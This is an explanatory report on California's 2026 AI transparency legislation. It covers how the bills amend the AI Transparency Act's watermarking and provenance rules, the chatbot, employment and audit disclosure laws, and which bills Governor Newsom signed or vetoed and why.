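# California's 2026 AI transparency bills: what they require and what Governor Newsom did with them

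## The laws and terms behind the 2026 bills

The California Legislature passed a group of AI transparency bills in the session that ended on August 31, 2026. They require companies that build or use artificial intelligence to disclose, for example, that software made a picture, that a customer is chatting with a program, or that an employer relied on an automated system in firing someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto each bill. Two of them amend the California AI Transparency Act, a 2024 statute that took effect in August 2026 and supplies most of the terms used in the bills.

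### How a bill becomes law at the end of a session

California's Legislature meets in two-year sessions, and the state constitution bars both houses from passing most bills on or after September 1 of the second year. The California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) therefore reserved August 17 to 31 for floor votes and kept nearly all committees from meeting. Gonsalves & Son's *Legislative update from Sacramento* (2026) gives August 28 as the last day for amendments, because lawmakers must publish a bill in its final form for 72 hours before they vote on it. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

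The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or do nothing. A veto sends the bill back with the governor's objections, and two thirds of each house can override it. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law. Under Article IV of Justia's *California Constitution*, a bill that the Legislature passed before September 1, and that is on the governor's desk on or after that date, becomes a statute unless the governor returns it by September 30. Because the date is fixed, a bill that arrives in mid-September has the same deadline as one that arrived in August, although lawyers often describe the deadline as a 30-day countdown, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) does. Earlier in the year, the governor usually has 12 days. California has no "pocket veto", which lets a president kill a federal bill by ignoring it, according to the California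 Department of General Services' *BILLS (AB/SB)*. When a bill is left unsigned, the Secretary of State certifies that the deadline has passed and assigns a chapter number, as set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*. Signed bills get chapter numbers too, and a bill that has become law by either route is usually called "chaptered".

Most new laws take effect on the first January 1 after a 90-day period that runs from enactment, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600*. A bill signed on September 30, 2026 completes its 90 days on December 29, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A bill can also set a later date for the duties it imposes.

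Urgency statutes are the main exception. They take effect as soon as they become law, but they need a two-thirds vote in each house (27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly). The constitution reserves them for measures "necessary for immediate preservation of the public peace, health, or safety", as quoted in *Urgency Clause Statutes in California Legislation* (Micheli, 2019). SB 1000, the 2026 rewrite of the 2024 AI Transparency Act, carried an urgency clause because its author wanted it in force before the Act's first duties began on August 2. The Senate passed the bill 33 to 1, but it did not become law by that date, so the Act took effect in its older form. On August 10, the bill was still item 61 on the Assembly's list of measures awaiting a final vote, according to the trade outlet TechInformed.

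### How many bills, and which ones concern transparency

Sources differ on how many AI bills were in the 2026 package. The day after the session closed, Miller (2026) put the number at more than 20 in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*. The law firm Wiley listed 19 under "Key AI Legislation" in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). VinciWorks, a compliance-training company, says in its blog post *California's AI rulebook just got bigger. The world is watching* (2026) that one account of the main package gives 16 and broader counts give around 30. It attributes the difference to how people define "AI-related" but names no source for either figure, so 30 is the least reliable of these counts.

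Totals vary with which bills are counted as AI bills. Wiley's list includes AB 2, which makes social media platforms liable for carelessly injuring children, whether or not AI is involved, and AB 1331, which stops employers from surveilling workers in bathrooms. Without those two, the list has 17 bills. Adding the children's online-safety bills, which Wiley files under privacy, brings the total above 20.

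A bill is best counted as a transparency bill if its main duty, or a substantial one, is to disclose, notify, label, register or submit to audit. Wiley lists only SB 1000 and AB 2713, both amendments to the AI Transparency Act, under the heading "AI Transparency", which is too narrow because many of the disclosure duties are in bills about other subjects. The broader test adds SB 1050 (advertisements with synthetic performers), AB 1609 (customer-service chatbots), SB 951 (notices of AI-related layoffs), AB 1405 (a public registry of AI auditors), SB 813 (outside bodies that assess AI risks) and SB 1119 (child-safety audits of companion chatbots). It leaves out SB 867 and AB 1979 because they are prohibitions. SB 867 bans companion chatbots in toys, and AB 1979 keeps AI from performing clinical work reserved to licensed professionals.

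SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is harder to classify as a transparency bill because its best-known provision bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. But an employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a human corroborate the output, give the worker a notice afterwards and, on request, describe the data it used (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). This disclosure duty is substantial enough to count SB 947 as a transparency measure.

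### The AI Transparency Act as the Legislature first wrote it

Lawmakers wrote the Act with deepfakes in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a June 2026 staff analysis, describes a Hong Kong case in which a multinational company lost $25.6 million after a video conference where everyone except the victim was fake. Under the Legislature's plan, which the analysis also explains, generators mark what they make, cameras mark a good share of what they record, and big online services show people the marks. Senator Josh Becker's 2024 bill, SB 942, covered generators, and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's 2025 bill, AB 853, added cameras and online services.

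SB 942 applies to a "covered provider", meaning anyone who creates a generative AI system that the public in California can use and that has more than a million visitors or users a month. Systems that write text fall within the definition, but the law's requirements cover only images, video and audio, so an essay written by a chatbot does not need to be marked. The law also exempts products that provide only games, television, films or interactive experiences that users did not generate.

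The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) gave covered providers three duties. The main one is to include a latent disclosure, a mark that software can read but a viewer does not notice, in every image, video or audio clip their systems create. To the extent "technically feasible and reasonable", the mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. It must also follow "widely accepted industry standards" and, as far as technology allows, be impossible or extremely hard to remove.

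Providers had to give users the option of including a manifest disclosure, a label that a person can readily see or hear. If a user chose to include it, the label had to clearly and conspicuously identify the content as AI-generated.

The last duty in SB 942 was to offer a free public "AI detection tool". Someone uploads a file or pastes a link, and the tool reports whether that provider's system made or altered the content. The tool must display system provenance data (information about the content's authenticity, or the device or system used to make it, that can't reasonably be tied to a particular user) and must withhold personal data. Other software must be able to query the tool directly. The provider may not keep uploaded files longer than compliance requires. The tool is much more limited than a general AI detector, because someone with a suspicious picture of unknown origin would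 have to guess which company's tool to try.

SB 942 also covered companies that license a generator from someone else. The provider had to require them by contract to keep the marking function working, and had to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had disabled the function. Each violation of the Act carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

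SB 1000 changes a good deal of this. Among other things it removes the user threshold and the optional visible label.

### What AB 853 added in 2025

Newsom approved AB 853 on October 13, 2025. It moved the start date of the California AI Transparency Act from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and extended the Act's duties to three more kinds of company.

From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data, which records where content came from and any changes made to it. A large online platform is a social media, file-sharing or mass-messaging service, or a stand-alone search engine, that had more than 2 million unique monthly users in the preceding 12 months. A mass-messaging service lets a user send content to more than 100 people at once. As enacted, AB 853 required platforms to tell users whether provenance data was available and which system or camera made the content,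 and to let them inspect the details. It also barred platforms from knowingly removing the data, to the extent technically feasible. AB 2713 revises these duties.

Sites that host downloadable models come under the Act on the same date. Many generators are available as model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run at home. AB 853 forbids a hosting site from knowingly making available a system that does not place the required disclosures. The provision is one sentence long and sets out no procedure for checking models, and the word "knowingly" leaves a site that never checks fairly well protected. The drafting is also loose. The Act defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but regulates a "GenAI system hosting platform", and the clause that makes each day a new violation lists providers, platforms and camera makers but not hosting sites.

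The requirements for camera makers take effect on January 1, 2028, and cover any device that records photographs, video or sound, including phones and voice recorders. Makers must give users the option of including a latent disclosure with the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. They must also have devices embed latent disclosures by default. Both requirements apply only as far as the technology and prevailing standards permit. They cover only devices first produced for sale in California on or after January 1, 2028, so phones now in use are exempt. For years, most genuine photographs will carry no mark, so a missing mark will be poor evidence of whether a photograph is genuine. Senator Becker has made a related complaint that visible labels imply that anything unlabeled is authentic.

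The 2024 and 2025 bills set different standards for provenance data. AB 853, the 2025 bill, requires platforms to read the data only if it complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". SB 942, the 2024 bill, holds generators to a vaguer standard, consistency with "widely accepted industry standards". Becker's statement in the committee analysis overstates the gap by saying that SB 942 has no such requirement at all. Still, a developer could argue that its own watermark met SB 942's wording, while no platform had a duty to look for it.

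### How a file carries a mark

Four techniques do the work. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded street in Sacramento.

The generator first writes metadata, which the Act defines as "structural or descriptive information about data". An ordinary photograph's metadata may include the camera, the time and the precise location. For the picture of the flooded street, the metadata is a short record with the developer's name, the system and version, the date and an identifier. The record accompanies the picture but isn't visible in it, and anyone with common software can delete or rewrite it.

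A digital signature makes changes to a picture or its record detectable. The developer's software computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if even one pixel does, puts it in the record, and signs the record with a key that only the developer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the developer's name. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with a widely discussed standard for such records, calls this a hard binding. According to C2PA's own explainer, as reported by TechInformed, people can still remove the metadata altogether. AB 853 defines a digital signature by its function, which is to identify "the user or entity that attests" to the information, and excludes the signature's contents from the Act's category of personal provenance data. A platform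 therefore doesn't have to hide the name of a photographer who signs a picture.

The watermark is part of the image itself. Some watermarks are visible logos, but a latent disclosure calls for an invisible one. The generator adjusts pixels in a pattern too faint to notice, and software that knows the pattern can detect it even after the metadata is gone. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the technology as in its infancy and says that screenshot tools, file compression and image editors can remove the marks relatively easily.

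A fingerprint is a compact description of how a picture looks. The developer computes it and stores it in a database beside the signed record, without adding anything to the file. Later, software can compute the fingerprint of a copy found online and search for a close match. A hash doesn't work for this because any edit changes it completely, whereas a good fingerprint changes very little when someone resizes the image. C2PA groups fingerprints with invisible watermarks as soft bindings, which can be used to find a record that the file has lost.

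If the picture's maker uploads the original file to a large social network after January 1, 2027, the network's software reads the record and shows a notice that a generator made the image. Viewers can open the notice for details. If the maker uploads a screenshot instead, viewers will probably see no notice. The screenshot lacks the metadata and signature, though the watermark may survive. A fingerprint search might still find the original record, but AB 853 refers to data "embedded into or attached to" content, and it is doubtful that this requires a platform to search an outside database.

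Marks can also make genuine images look fake. The committee's analysis describes how someone can feed a genuine photograph into a generator and get it back unaltered except for a new watermark. A real photograph of a flooded street would then be marked as AI-generated. A mark shows that a file passed through a particular system, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the pictured event happened.

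### Two laws on what developers publish about their models

Two other recent laws concern the models themselves rather than their output. AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act of 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they trained their systems on. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin wrote the bill, which passed the Senate 38 to 0 and the Assembly 75 to 0, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*. The coalition is an interested party, since its founders testified for the bill and suggested changes to it. It later supported SB 1000 as well.

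SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is a safety law that places its heaviest duties on large developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. These developers must publish a framework on their websites describing how they have taken national standards, international standards and industry best practice into account, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law also lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and allows the Attorney General to seek civil penalties. Developers must also send that office summaries of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Manatt's *California Privacy and AI Roundup 2025* (2025), which calls the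 bill a "mulligan", a second try at regulating AI. Newsom presented it as a balance between safety and innovation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and had traded away safety and liability provisions. The governor's summary of the law mentions no outside audit, which suggests that the public must rely mainly on companies' own accounts of their precautions.

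## Which bills Newsom signed and which he vetoed

Newsom signed all ten AI transparency bills. He signed the first two on September 9 and the last five on September 30, his deadline to act. The dates and chapter numbers in the table come from the bill tracker of CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, and, for one bill, from GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

| Bill | Who must disclose | Signed | Chapter | Start date |
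|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1000 | Developers of image, video and audio generators | September 30 | 861 | September 30, 2026 |
| AB 2713 | Large online platforms | September 30 | 856 | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 1050 | Advertisers that use synthetic performers | September 16 | 246 | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1609 | Large businesses with customer-service chatbots | September 28 | 733 | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 1159 | No one; it bars passing AI off as a person before a government agency | September 30 | 863 | January 1, 2027 |
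| SB 947 | Employers that rely primarily on automated systems to discipline or fire | September 30 | 859 | July 1, 2027 |
| SB 951 | Employers that order mass layoffs because of AI | September 30 | 860 | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 813 | Independent verification organizations | September 9 | 179 | January 1, 2027; the state must set up the system by January 1, 2028 |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | September 9 | 178 | January 1, 2027 |
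| SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | September 10 | 190 | July 1, 2027 |

Most of the bills take effect on the default date, January 1, 2027. SB 1000 is an urgency statute, so it took effect when Newsom signed it. By then, large developers had been subject to the AI Transparency Act's 2024 wording for 59 days.

SB 1159, by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, is a borderline entry. It is a prohibition and requires no disclosure, although its title includes the phrase "transparency and governance". It is in the table because it deals with people who conceal their use of AI and lets agencies use the disclosure verification tools that developers must offer under the AI Transparency Act.

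Summaries from mid-September don't reliably show the final outcome. When Tobey and colleagues published theirs on September 15, Newsom had signed the audit bills and several chatbot bills, but the bills on employers, advertisers and platforms were still pending. Trackers can also be misleading. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's last action as August 26, but the chaptered text just below gives an approval date of September 9.

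### The vetoes, and a bill on training data

The AI and data vetoes that reporters and lawyers describe concern matters other than transparency. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom vetoed two AI bills that would have protected health care workers. An earlier version of the story, *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026), listed two health care bills as undecided, and these are almost certainly the ones he vetoed. SB 903 would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI. AB 2575 would have protected health care workers from retaliation for refusing to follow an AI-generated recommendation. As described, neither is a transparency bill, though descriptions this short could omit a minor notice clause.

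AB 1542 also failed. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), a law-firm post updated on October 14, reports that Newsom signed every privacy, AI and advertising bill it covers except this one. AB 1542 would have amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy statute, to ban companies from selling sensitive personal information, whether or not they used AI.

AB 412 would have required developers to list the copyrighted works they used to train generative AI, whereas the 2024 training-data law requires only a summary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says compliance is impossible because developers train on enormous collections and have no reliable way to match each item with a copyright owner. Supporters reply that artists and writers cannot enforce their rights if they cannot find out whether a company used their work. That is a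 good reason to want the list, but it doesn't answer the objection that nobody could compile one. The bill stalled in the Senate in 2025 and remained eligible for a vote in 2026. It does not appear to have reached Newsom, whose September 30 summary of new AI laws does not mention training data.

### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom's public reasons are short and come mostly from press releases. The longest is *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, which his office issued on September 30, 2026. It puts the changes to the AI Transparency Act under the heading "Know what's real. Know what's AI." and describes their purpose as preventing deception. On the employment bills, Newsom said that AI should expand opportunity and not come at the expense of workers and families.

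AB 853 had already barred large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, but the release presents the ban on deleting digital watermarks, evidently in AB 2713, as a new protection. According to CalMatters, AB 2713 revises the earlier ban, mainly by extending it to content that users download from a platform. The release understates the scope of SB 1159, mentioning only public comments at local government meetings. The law also covers public-records requests, state rulemaking and environmental review.

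Newsom used the same announcement to publicize an executive order declaring that California will keep calling artificial intelligence "Artificial Intelligence", and he added that "super intelligence" was clearly not coming from the White House. CalMatters staff noted in *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) that the governor, who had 1,160 bills to decide on, wanted to draw particular attention to AI and his opposition to President Trump.

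Newsom signed AB 1609, by Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, on September 28 in a batch of six bills that also dealt with loud streaming advertisements and library cards for teenagers. His reason was convenience. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), a news item based on the governor's release, quotes him as wanting "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots". In the release, the requirement that companies disclose when a representative is a chatbot comes second to the promise of a human within 15 minutes.

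The governor's office described the two audit laws as the first standards in the country for independent third-party audits and assessments of AI, and CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* repeats that description. WilmerHale, however, counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification of AI, alongside Connecticut and Virginia. Both claims can be true only if "standards" means something narrower than a state-recognized framework, so "first" is best treated as promotion. According to CIO Dive, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, gave a more substantial reason, saying that AI models need more oversight as the public learns about the risks they could pose to humanity.

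Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, the day he approved a large package of child-safety bills at a ceremony in front of the Golden Gate Bridge. The package went well beyond disclosure. It included limits on chatbot sessions, for example, according to LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). "Parents can't compete," Newsom said at the ceremony, referring to the engineering and algorithms behind the products their children use. His remark explains why the state should restrain these companies, but it explains less well why SB 1119 relies on audits.

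Newsom approved SB 1050 on September 16. Legally, Senator Ashby's bill is a consumer measure, officially titled "False advertising: synthetic performers" (GovBuddy, *SB 1050*, 2026). Labor writers see it as a jobs measure. Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026) groups it with September laws that keep AI from replacing state university faculty and public school employees. Labeling synthetic performers doesn't stop an advertiser from replacing an actor, though it may make doing so less attractive.

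### Why 2026 went differently from 2025

Newsom was harder on technology bills in 2025, when he vetoed six, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The most relevant was SB 7, McNerney's first attempt at a No Robo Bosses Act and the predecessor of SB 947. SB 7 would have made employers tell workers in advance about automated systems used in employment decisions. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that such systems can harm workers but objected that the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements on any business using even a harmless tool.

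SB 947 largely addresses that objection. An employer must give notice only after it has disciplined or fired someone, and only if it relied primarily on an automated system to make the decision. Using software to schedule shifts would not require notice.

AB 1018, a broader bill on automated decisions that is sometimes mentioned alongside SB 7, never reached Newsom in 2025 because its author held it back before a final Senate vote. Committees also put off some other technology bills until the next session, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* (2025).

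Lawmakers also cut back SB 947 and several other bills during the 2026 session, which may help to explain why Newsom signed them all. The bill histories show how much went:

- SB 947 lost an appeals process, workers' right to sue and its coverage of contractors, as Lost Coast Outpost reports. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows a further cut. Earlier drafts entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of the data behind a decision, and the final text entitles them to a description of it.
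- SB 951 began as a separate act on technological displacement. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), an early draft required 90 days' notice and up to 60 days' back pay if an employer failed to give it. Workers at companies with more than 100 workers would have had the first bid on other jobs there. The same draft required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI. The final bill adds information to a layoff notice that employers already had to send, and has the state publish summaries.
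- AB 1609 originally gave large online businesses five minutes to connect a customer with a human. In the final version, which CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, a large business must make a good-faith effort to do so within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment.
- SB 1119 once required the Attorney General to publish an annual report on the audits of companion chatbots. The signed version, according to CalMatters, lets the Attorney General obtain an audit report for cause and keeps it confidential.

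The last of these cuts matters most for transparency because it removed the main way the public would have learned what the auditors found. But lawmakers also removed a provision that would have helped developers in injury lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under an early draft, if an approved organization had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

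Politics is another possible explanation. After Newsom vetoed SB 7, the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, and union leaders from several states warned in February 2026 that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. He is widely expected to run, and in September he visited South Carolina, which votes first in the 2028 Democratic primary. Union pressure may well have helped SB 947, but it can't explain every decision, because the two health care bills he vetoed were also on the unions' list. For SB 947, the narrower notice requirement is at least as good an explanation, because it addressed Newsom's complaint about SB 7.

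### What unions and businesses made of the outcome

By Johnson's count, Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pressed for. The story's headline originally said that labor had got "only some" of what it demanded, then changed to "most" after the last decisions were known. The count supports "most", but it leaves out what the bills lost before they reached Newsom. Given those losses, "only some" was a reasonable description of SB 947 and SB 951.

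The bills unions supported also overlap only partly with the transparency bills. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, praised four laws as the first of their kind in the country. Two of them, SB 947 and SB 951, require disclosure. The other two restrict surveillance. AB 1331 covers workplace bathrooms, and AB 1883 covers tools that predict workers' emotions or collect data from their brains.

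Labor leaders publicly welcomed the signings, with reservations. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) "declared victory" in its press release, and Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called September 30 a historic day. But Gonzalez told CalMatters that Newsom was "catching up" with public opinion on AI and that SB 947 "should be a stronger bill". The health care vetoes were the main disappointment. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, where her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. She called the signings a big win but was unhappy about the vetoes.

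In a letter to Newsom before the signings, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler described the nine bills as "a floor" for protecting workers. After the signings, she called the new laws some of the strongest in any state. The federation has not endorsed Newsom for president, and a spokesperson said it was too soon to discuss whom it would support.

Outside the unions, Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that this was "a breakthrough moment in tech policy", because no rules had previously governed employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Merchant counts the laws among the strongest AI protections for workers in the United States, though partly because there are hardly any others.

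Business groups concentrated their criticism on SB 947. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, led the opposition and argued that the bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" that would make compliance difficult, as WilmerHale reports. CalChamber published this criticism in an article on September 18, after the last amendments, so it applies to the text Newsom signed. The concern is fair because the law depends on whether an employer relied "primarily" or "solely" on software, and few managers record how much weight they gave to a score. CalChamber still claimed "strong results" for the business community from the session in the article's headline.

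In a post, WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies, urges organizations that rely on AI to closely follow the two audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, because outside assessments may become a larger part of compliance. Law firms have a commercial interest in making new rules sound demanding, and neither law had produced a working system when the firm wrote. While Newsom was deciding on the bills, executives of leading AI companies were in Washington to endorse a federal plan that favors self-regulation.

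## What generative AI developers must mark and let people check (SB 1000)

SB 1000 rewrites the duties that the 2024 AI Transparency Act placed on companies that make image, video and audio generators. A developer must put a hidden mark in what its system produces, give the public a free tool that reads the mark, and act when it learns that a business customer has switched the marking off. The 2024 law had a version of each duty, but only for systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 extended all the duties to smaller developers when it took effect on September 30, 2026. Legislative staff described the bill as a clean-up of the 2024 law, which is fair enough for large developers.

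### Which systems the Act now covers

The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines a covered provider as a person that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The definition sets no minimum size and doesn't mention price, revenue or where the developer is based, so a free tool that a student abroad puts online falls under the Act if Californians can use it.

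Two phrases in the definition are open to argument. The Act does not define when a system is "publicly accessible", which matters to developers that sell only to businesses under contract. It also does not specify how much work counts as "producing" a system. A company that only puts its own website in front of another company's model has a decent argument that it produced nothing, but the argument is weaker for someone who downloads and alters an open-weight model. According to the California Legislature's April committee analysis, lawmakers removed the user threshold so that the duties would also fall on "those who download and modify open-source systems".

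One exemption covers products that provide only video games that users did not generate. The 2024 version also covered television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences". The bill as introduced limited the exemption to games that cannot produce highly realistic images. In June Becker restored the 2024 wording after negotiations with the industry, but on August 21 the Assembly cut everything except games. Film studios probably lose little from the cut, because a studio that uses a generator in-house does not offer it to the public and so isn't a covered provider. The cut matters more for interactive entertainment that generates scenes during use.

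The other exemption lasts until January 1, 2029, and covers systems "designed to primarily function as assistive technology", such as a voice generator for people who cannot speak. A general-purpose voice cloner that some disabled people use would not qualify. A developer that falsely claims the exemption faces ten times the Act's usual fine.

SB 1000 still does not require providers to mark text, although its definition of generative AI includes systems that write it. According to the California Legislature's June committee analysis, standards for watermarking images and video have progressed, while "how text should be watermarked is far less clear". The maker of a text-only chatbot is therefore a covered provider with nothing to mark. On a literal reading, it must still offer the public a tool for checking images, even though its system cannot make them.

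### What the hidden mark must contain

Suppose two people in Fresno run an image generator called PixelBarn, which has 40,000 monthly users, or 4 percent of the old threshold. On November 12, 2026, a customer uses it to generate a photo of a flooded street and exports the file. The file's latent disclosure must convey the first five facts below. From 2029, latent disclosures must also convey the sixth.

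| Required field | Entry for this picture |
|---|---|
| Name of the covered provider | PixelBarn LLC |
| Name and version of the system | PixelBarn Image 2.1 |
| Time and date of creation or alteration | November 12, 2026, 2:32 p.m. |
| Unique identifier | PB-7F3C-90A2 |
| Whether the system created or altered the content | Created |
| Whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology | Left out until January 1, 2029 |

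The mark can contain these facts or link to a permanent web page that does. A link suits watermarks, which usually have room for only a short code. But a two-person firm that may close in a few years would find it hard to guarantee a permanent page, and the Act makes no provision for firms that close.

The "created or altered" field is new. The 2024 law required a hidden mark only in content that a system created, but SB 1000 also requires one in content that a system altered. If the customer uploads a real photograph and has PixelBarn erase a parked car, the exported file needs a mark with the entry "altered". Anyone who reads the mark can then tell that the image was edited rather than created by the system, but not what was changed.

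Some edits are too small to count. The Act calls them minor modifications and lists them:

- changes to brightness, contrast or color
- sharpening
- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversions
- denoising and removal of background noise in audio

Most of these are harmless, but a few are broader than they look. Cropping can remove a person from a picture. AI tools for sharpening and enlarging often invent detail, such as the features of a blurred face, and a developer could plausibly call that "sharpening" or "scaling". The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, asked in the spring for a more specific list. The June amendments struck "resampling" and narrowed "resizing" to "file resizing", but kept "sharpening" and "scaling".

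Someone can get a genuine photograph marked as artificial by passing it through a generator. Under the list, the Act does not require a mark if the generator returns the photograph unchanged or only changes its format. It doesn't forbid one either, so a developer that marks every exported file will go on marking genuine photographs.

The mark must convey the right facts and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". It must also work with the developer's verification tool and either comply with "widely recognized industry standards" or be interoperable with them.

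These requirements apply only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and the biggest uncertainty in SB 1000 is how much that phrase weakens them. Metadata alone can hardly pass the removal test, since anyone can delete it, and committee staff thought watermarks were easy to strip too. If no current technique passes, a developer can argue that it has done what is feasible. It probably can't cite expense as an excuse, because the 2024 law required the fields only so far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", and SB 1000 drops "and reasonable". But SB 1000 is looser in another respect, because its feasibility limit covers the whole duty, while the 2024 law's requirement to follow industry standards had no such limit.

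Becker also wanted platforms to be able to read developers' marks. As introduced, SB 1000 would have let a developer ignore industry standards if its own tool could detect the mark, but he removed that option in March. The final text still leaves a small gap. It defines provenance data as information in a format that follows, or works with, specifications from an established standards-setting body, and platforms must look for these formats. But the rule for hidden marks refers only to "widely recognized industry standards". A watermark that many companies recognize but no standards body has adopted might therefore satisfy the developer's duty, and a social network might not read it.

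### The tool for checking a file

The 2024 law called the public tool an "AI detection tool", and SB 1000 renames it a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because such software looks for a mark and reports what it contains, rather than examining the picture itself for signs that AI made it. If someone has removed the mark, the tool may well find nothing, so failing to find a mark does not show that a picture is real.

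SB 1000 keeps most of the tool's design from the 2024 law. The tool must still be free, accept an upload or a link, and let other software query it. Developers must still collect feedback on how well it works and use relevant feedback in any attempt to improve it. They could already reasonably limit access to protect their generators from demonstrable security risks, and SB 1000 also lets them limit it to prevent malicious use of the tool. That is sensible, since someone with unlimited access could keep altering a marked picture until the tool stopped recognizing it.

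The change that helps small developers most lets them use somebody else's tool. PixelBarn can send people to an outside service if the service meets all the Act's requirements, can read PixelBarn's marks, and is clearly and conspicuously accessible from inside the generator. A "check a picture" button in the main menu would probably be enough. But PixelBarn still depends on the service. If the service stops accepting links, for example, PixelBarn is out of compliance even though it changed nothing.

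SB 1000 also changes the privacy rules for the verification tool, which may show personal information found in a file only if the person concerned has expressly agreed to include it. Before agreeing, that person must see a notice explaining what the tool may reveal and that the information cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. This lets photographers who want credit include their names in the record. The bill deletes the 2024 law's separate category of "personal provenance data," which excluded the contents of digital signatures. The tool therefore seems to need a user's consent to display their name from a signature, as it does for other personal information.

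A developer may not collect, keep, sell or share personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they check, beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act. The one exception is for contacting users who have opted in. But SB 1000 drops the 2024 rule against keeping uploaded files for longer than necessary, so nothing in the Act now stops a developer from keeping an uploaded picture that contains no personal information.

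One of the privacy rules could have much larger effects than lawmakers probably intended. A covered provider may not require users to give personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act before they can use its verification tool *or its generative AI system*. The Act takes its definition of personal information from the state's consumer privacy law, which includes names and email addresses. Since nothing in the Act requires developers to know who their users are, a literal reading would forbid PixelBarn, or the developer of a text-only chatbot, to require an email address at sign-up. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the rule among the changes that developers need to note.

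The drafting history supports a narrower reading. In the March version, a cross-reference confined the limit to personal details that a user agrees to embed in a file, so its purpose was apparently to stop developers from requiring people to embed those details in order to use a generator. The June amendments replaced the cross-reference with the general phrase "to comply with this chapter". A court would probably prefer the narrower reading to one that outlaws ordinary accounts, but the bill's wording favors the broader one.

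### When a licensee switches the marking off

Suppose PixelBarn licenses its generator to a greeting-card company. When it grants the license, PixelBarn must notify the card company of what the Act requires of it. On Monday, November 16, at 9 a.m., PixelBarn learns from a customer's email that the card company has modified the software so that its pictures carry no mark.

PixelBarn now has 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday, to end the company's right to use the system or send the company a notice. The notice must say that the company is breaking the rules and that PixelBarn will have to report it to the Attorney General if it does not fix the violation. After receiving the notice, the company has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system, including any copy or modified version, and to tell PixelBarn which it did. If the notice arrives at the last minute, that period ends at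 9 a.m. the following Monday, so the longest permitted delay between discovery and repair is a week.

If PixelBarn hears nothing, or hears that the company has done neither, it must report the company to the Attorney General, whose office must set up a way to receive such reports. The Act sets no deadline for PixelBarn's report.

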